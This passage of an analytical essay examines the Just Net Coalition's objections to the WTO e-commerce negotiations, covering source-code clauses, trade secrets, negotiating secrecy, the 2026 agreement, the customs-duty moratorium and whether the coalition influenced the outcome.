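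The trade-secret argument is stronger. Copyright protects a program's text but not its method, and patents expire. Developers therefore often rely on secrecy, as Mahusin and Prilliadi note. Once a competitor has the code, the company can't make it secret again. Irion traces the clause to disputes with countries, including China, that made companies disclose valuable information in return for market access. She quotes an OECD paper on officials who used certification and approval procedures to obtain such information without any apparent need for it. The clause is hard to draft because officials can use a check before sale both to catch a biased system and to extract a company's secrets.

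Jones and colleagues reply that existing WTO rules on intellectual property already protect confidential information, and that companies can enforce trade-secret law themselves but normally can't invoke a source-code clause. These protections are less reassuring when the government that took the code also runs the courts. Their stronger reply to the businesses is that the governments that force disclosure have not signed treaties containing the clause.

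Companies may also claim secrecy for code that doesn't deserve it. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a dispute over a breathalyser whose supposedly proprietary code consisted mainly of general algorithms. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) proposes confidentiality agreements and disclosure in stages. A company would first describe its data sources and the system's objectives, and reveal more only if that description suggested a problem. A regulator could probably require the first stage under any of the four treaties, since that stage doesn't require source code.

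### The loss of technology transfer

The April 2019 signatories argued that every country that industrialised successfully had protected its young industries, and that developing countries need "active policies of technology transfer" to do the same. The critics are right that the clause would restrict such policies. Its supporters want to stop governments from demanding know-how in return for market access, and the investigation exception would not allow it either, because the safeguards would prevent a regulator from passing the code to local firms. JNC's 2021 proposal for compulsory technology transfer would conflict with the clause wherever a government made handing over source code a condition of selling the software.

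Governments can still acquire source code by paying for it, funding open-source projects or requiring it in purchasing contracts. Indonesia requires suppliers of custom software for the public sector to hand over the source code or deposit it in escrow, according to Mahusin and Prilliadi. This secures the government's own systems but doesn't by itself give local companies the right to build products from the code.

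The campaigners offer no example of a poor country that built a software industry by demanding foreign code. As with demands for local data centres, a government with a small market has little leverage. If a company did comply, local programmers could learn a good deal from the code of a payments or logistics program, but less from the code of an AI system without the weights, data and computing power.

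## Why did it reject the WTO as the forum, and what became of the talks?

JNC would have objected to the talks even if the proposed clauses had been milder. It argued against governments settling internet issues in secret in 2017, and against some governments settling them without the others in 2019.

### The argument against secrecy

JNC addressed its December 2017 statement partly to others who work on internet governance. According to Raja, the coalition thought these people accepted secrecy in trade negotiations and had concluded that, because some internet questions concern trade, negotiators could decide those questions in secret.

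JNC rejected all secrecy in trade negotiations. It argued that negotiators often need secrecy when one side gains at another's expense, but not normally when everyone gains. Governments present trade talks as good for everyone, but their insistence on secrecy made JNC doubt this. JNC also held that the public had a right to know if governments were bargaining away privacy or free speech.

The inference is weak. Two governments can both gain from a deal and still compete over how to divide the gain. A country that would accept a rule taking effect after two years has reason to hide that while it asks for five. Farzaneh Badiei of the Internet Governance Project wrote in the comments under the group's 2017 article that trade negotiations cannot always be transparent. Richard Hill of JNC's steering committee replied by repeating the coalition's argument, and asked how anyone could get the principles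 right in a forum where civil society had no voice.

JNC's better, more practical argument was that an outsider who could read the draft might catch a mistake the negotiators had missed, and it used its worry about open-source software as an example. Governments could answer most of this complaint by publishing drafts while keeping their final offers confidential. The public got to read the November 2023 draft because someone leaked it.

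Hill also quoted the Global Commission on Internet Governance, which viewed trade agreements more favorably than JNC did. The commission thought these agreements brought the internet substantial benefits, but that closed negotiations could hide those benefits from the public.

JNC also worried that, after the talks, WTO tribunals might have to judge whether a country's technology rules were "reasonable" or "not more burdensome than necessary". The coalition said WTO adjudication had historically favoured commercial interests, but Raja's account gives no cases to support this.

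### The charge of hypocrisy

In January 2019 the Just Net Coalition accused the governments behind the e-commerce talks of applying opposite principles in different forums. Its best example was spam. In an expert group at the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, some governments refused to discuss how to reconcile the 1988 and 2012 versions of a treaty because countries disagreed about matters such as spam. At the WTO, some of the same governments treated disagreement as a reason for like-minded countries to negotiate binding rules on spam among themselves.

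A government could defend both positions if it trusted a small group of allies more than the full UN membership. But China took part in the e-commerce talks, so the participants were not especially like-minded. The charge of inconsistency against the governments therefore has some merit, though it doesn't show that a treaty on spam would be a bad idea.

The coalition wanted new UN forums for these questions. It relied on paragraph 69 of the Tunis Agenda, which governments adopted in 2005 at the UN's World Summit on the Information Society. The paragraph calls for "enhanced cooperation" so that governments can deal "on an equal footing" with international public policy for the internet, but not with day-to-day technical matters. The coalition argued that a group that excludes some states can't put governments on an equal footing. It accepted that the WTO should handle genuine trade questions,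 such as access to markets for digital services, as long as all members took part.

Paragraph 69 is a weak guarantee of openness because it concerns cooperation between governments. A UN committee of diplomats could shut out campaigners as the trade negotiators had. JNC complained that civil society had no place in the talks, yet its Delhi Declaration leaves public policy to the people's representatives alone. These positions seem to conflict, but they are compatible if civil society may read and comment on drafts while only governments decide. JNC would then have to let companies comment on the same terms, which it seems willing to do, since its 2017 statement welcomed "input from all stakeholders".

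The more serious difficulty was that the forum JNC preferred did not exist. The coalition complained that the mandate for enhanced cooperation had been "languishing", and blamed the governments that now wanted to make the rules elsewhere. In 2019, choosing the UN over the WTO would probably have meant no binding rules for years. That outcome suited JNC much better than, for example, a small exporter who wanted foreign courts to recognise electronic signatures.

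### How the three clauses disappeared

The United States pressed for the talks in 2017. In October 2023 it withdrew its support for the proposals on data flows, localisation and source code, saying it wanted room for its own debates about regulating technology. American business associations protested, but the government did not restore the proposals.

The leaked draft from the month after the withdrawal still included the flat ban on restricting data transfers. But the ban's sponsors had lost their most powerful ally, and China and the European Union each wanted something different. The text of July 2024 contained none of the three clauses, and the United States still did not endorse it.

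The agreement is now attached to the WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026). Most of it concerns practical matters such as electronic contracts, online customs forms and consumer protection. The table compares it with what JNC objected to between 2017 and 2019.

| JNC's objection | The agreement of March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Data-flow clause | Absent |
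| Localisation ban | Absent |
| Source-code clause | Absent |
| Ban on requiring foreign suppliers to have a local presence | Absent |
| Ban on requiring open-source software in public contracts | Absent, and public procurement is outside the agreement |
| Ban on customs duties for digital products | Present, between the parties |
| Trade rules on spam, authentication and cybersecurity | Present, but mostly flexible |

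On spam, a government may let people opt out of marketing messages, require their consent first, or reduce the messages in some other way. On cybersecurity, it only has to "endeavour" to do certain things. JNC lost the argument that such matters don't belong in a trade agreement, but these articles do little to restrict government policy. The phrase "not more burdensome than necessary" does appear in the annex on telecommunications, where it limits the universal service obligations that governments set, such as a duty to serve remote areas.

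Article 25 lets governments restrict data transfers to protect privacy if their laws also offer some general way to transfer data with safeguards. A complete ban on data exports would not meet that condition. But without a data-flow clause, governments need this exception much less.

The missing clauses could return, because Article 35 allows further negotiations on "outstanding issues" from an earlier draft. Industry groups that expressed regret in a March 2026 letter about the absence of data rules would presumably welcome this. But the parties can adopt an amendment only by consensus, so China, one of the participants, could block a strict data-flow clause if it ratifies the agreement. An amendment that changes the parties' obligations also binds only those that accept it.

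### The ban on customs duties

Article 11 bars the parties from charging customs duties on electronic transmissions between them. It defines a transmission to include its content, which rules out Indonesia's narrower reading of the old moratorium. A party could not tax a downloaded film at the border, but it could still apply internal taxes to it.

The ban is "permanent" in the sense that it has no expiry date, but the parties will review it in the fifth year and may amend it. A government that changes its mind sooner can leave the whole agreement on 60 days' notice.

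Opponents of such a ban say that it costs poorer countries revenue. Jose explains that governments lose the duties they once collected on physical books and films when these arrive electronically, and that many would also like to tax previously untaxed digital services. Some also want duties to protect young domestic firms. Supporters of the ban cite economic models in which the revenue is small and the harm to consumers and businesses is larger, and they recommend consumption taxes instead. Customs officers would also have to determine the value, origin and time of import of something that never passes through a port. No WTO member has yet charged such duties. Indonesia created a tariff heading for digital goods but set the rate at zero. The revenue argument is therefore speculative. The argument against giving up the option permanently is stronger, because many developing countries lack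 strong systems for collecting other taxes, international talks on taxing digital companies have stalled, and the United States has threatened trade measures against countries that tax those companies unilaterally.

### Outside WTO law

In February 2025, the participants asked the WTO's General Council to add the agreement to Annex 4, the part of WTO law that contains plurilateral agreements. Seven members opposed the request, and a second attempt in December also failed.

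India has been the main obstacle to new plurilateral agreements in general. Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026) summarises two of India's objections, that deals among some members violate the WTO's multilateral nature and that some subjects fall outside its mandate. Supporters see these deals as a way around the deadlock in talks among all members, and as a first step towards wider participation.

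On 28 March 2026, at the ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, the participants announced that they would go ahead with the agreement anyway. Kanth (2026), in *MC14*, noted that the United States stayed out of an agreement it had done much to start. Until the agreement becomes part of WTO law, the parties will settle disputes under procedures copied from the WTO's, with their own committee in charge and arbitrators hearing appeals.

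The Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, Australia (2026), in a joint announcement with Japan and Singapore, counted 66 participants accounting for about 70 per cent of world trade. Later sources give 67, probably because they count the EU as well as its 27 member states, all of which are WTO members. Chile said in June that it would soon join, but the figure in October was still 67.

The agreement takes effect after 45 members have accepted it. The EU's acceptance will count as 27, so the EU and 18 others would be enough. The coordinators called mid-2027 "an ambitious but feasible target", according to the WTO's *Members discuss preparations to bring E-Commerce Agreement into force by mid-2027*. Ziegler's *WTO: New agreement on digital trade* (2026) reports that Switzerland began a consultation on 14 October 2026 that runs until 28 January 2027.

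JNC had asked in 2019 whether a group that leaves out some states should make binding rules. The usual answer is that a willing group binds only itself, and under Article 3 the agreement creates no obligations for members that have not accepted it. Poorer countries that join may delay applying provisions for up to five years, with two more if they need them. The least developed countries face no formal disputes for their first seven years.

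But the participants also want to use the WTO's staff and machinery, which belong to all its members. The WTO's Director-General, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, agreed to act as depositary, the official who receives each country's acceptance, and the agreement provides for the WTO Secretariat to service it. Writing for Third World Network, Mohamadieh (2026) argued in *The unravelling of the WTO's institutional sanctity* that the Director-General had breached her mandate by committing WTO resources to a non-WTO agreement. Kanth reported that the Secretariat defended her decision by citing customary international law, including the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties.

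Governments took up the same dispute in the General Council on 14 and 15 July. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) describes a long debate in which even members that normally support plurilateral deals asked for clarity. The United States said the agreement was not a WTO agreement. Pakistan had no problem with its substance, but objected that nobody had consulted the other members about using WTO institutions. Okonjo-Iweala replied that she had complied with international law, but told the participants to settle the agreement's status with the other WTO members.

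The participants' coordinators circulated written answers to India's questions on 24 September. The argument continued at the council's meeting on 5 and 6 October, where the United States again said that Okonjo-Iweala had no authority to act as depositary and the EU disagreed, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is 'overloaded'* (2026).

There is little sign that the e-commerce agreement will enter WTO law soon. India proposed safeguards for plurilateral agreements in September, but it was unclear whether its resistance was softening, according to Trade β Blog's *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals* (2026). In October the African, Caribbean and Pacific group argued that such agreements must stay within the WTO's mandate and are no substitute for consensus. Five of the group's members, including Benin and Mauritius, participate in the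 e-commerce agreement. By 30 November no area of WTO negotiation had returned to substantive talks, according to the WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026). The next ministerial conference is due in 2028.

### The end of the moratorium

The customs moratorium among all WTO members lapsed at the same conference in Yaoundé, though hardly anyone still insisted that it should. India and South Africa had dropped their demand that it expire on schedule. Brazil and Türkiye wanted to extend it for two years, the United States wanted nearly five, until the end of 2030, and neither side gave way in time. Türkiye said in May that it would no longer block a temporary extension, but the General Council had still not agreed on anything in October, as Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reported.

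Digital Watch's *WTO Ministerial* points out that the lapse does not itself impose any duties. The moratorium also lapsed in 1999 and 2003, when the conferences collapsed over wider disagreements, and members later restored it. This time, a separate group of 23 members promised not to charge one another such duties from 8 May. Governments outside both groups are now free to charge them, unless another trade agreement prevents it.

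### The clauses in other agreements

The United States dropped the data clauses at the WTO but has since sought data commitments from individual countries. Jose cites Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation and has analysed recent American tariff deals with nine trading partners. The United States sought digital commitments by threatening higher tariffs on other goods, and did not open its own market in return. The commitments cover cross-border data flows, taxes on digital services and, in several deals, a permanent ban on customs duties for electronic transmissions. Indonesia agreed to abolish its tariff heading for digital goods.

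Jose's list does not mention source code, although "market access conditions" could include demands for it. India has done much to keep the e-commerce agreement out of WTO law, but it has accepted source-code clauses in its agreements with the United Kingdom and the EU, with exceptions for investigations.

This is an awkward result for JNC. A poor country negotiating alone with the United States has less bargaining power than it would in a group, and may get fewer exceptions. Jose warns that some of the new American arrangements may lack the kind of exceptions found in ordinary trade agreements. JNC opposed bilateral deals too, but keeping a rule out of the WTO does little for a country that then accepts it under the threat of tariffs.

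### Did JNC change the outcome?

The American reversal and the disagreement among the remaining participants best explain the missing clauses. India and South Africa had refused to join the talks, so they could not remove anything from the draft. They may have encouraged the participants to choose a milder text, since everyone knew the agreement would need their consent to enter WTO law. Their main effect came later, when they and others refused that consent.

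Campaigners probably had the most influence in Washington, where American consumer and digital rights groups had lobbied against the clauses, mainly over privacy, competition and the regulation of AI at home. The government's explanation for its reversal reflected those concerns and had little to do with JNC's plan for digital industrialisation in poorer countries. JNC's last known trade statement in its own name came more than two years before the reversal.

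The coalition's ideas were closer to those of some developing countries, most clearly Nigeria, which proposed an exemption from the data rules. But Nigeria could have reached that position without the coalition's help, and the other participants did not adopt its proposal.

A link through Third World Network is easier to imagine because this JNC member follows the WTO closely and writes for delegates as well as campaigners. Mohamadieh published her criticism of the Director-General in May, before India circulated its questions for the July meeting. But the General Council had also discussed the matter in May, so the order of events doesn't show who influenced whom. Campaigners can persuade delegates privately without leaving a record, but the reasons governments gave publicly make sense without JNC's influence.
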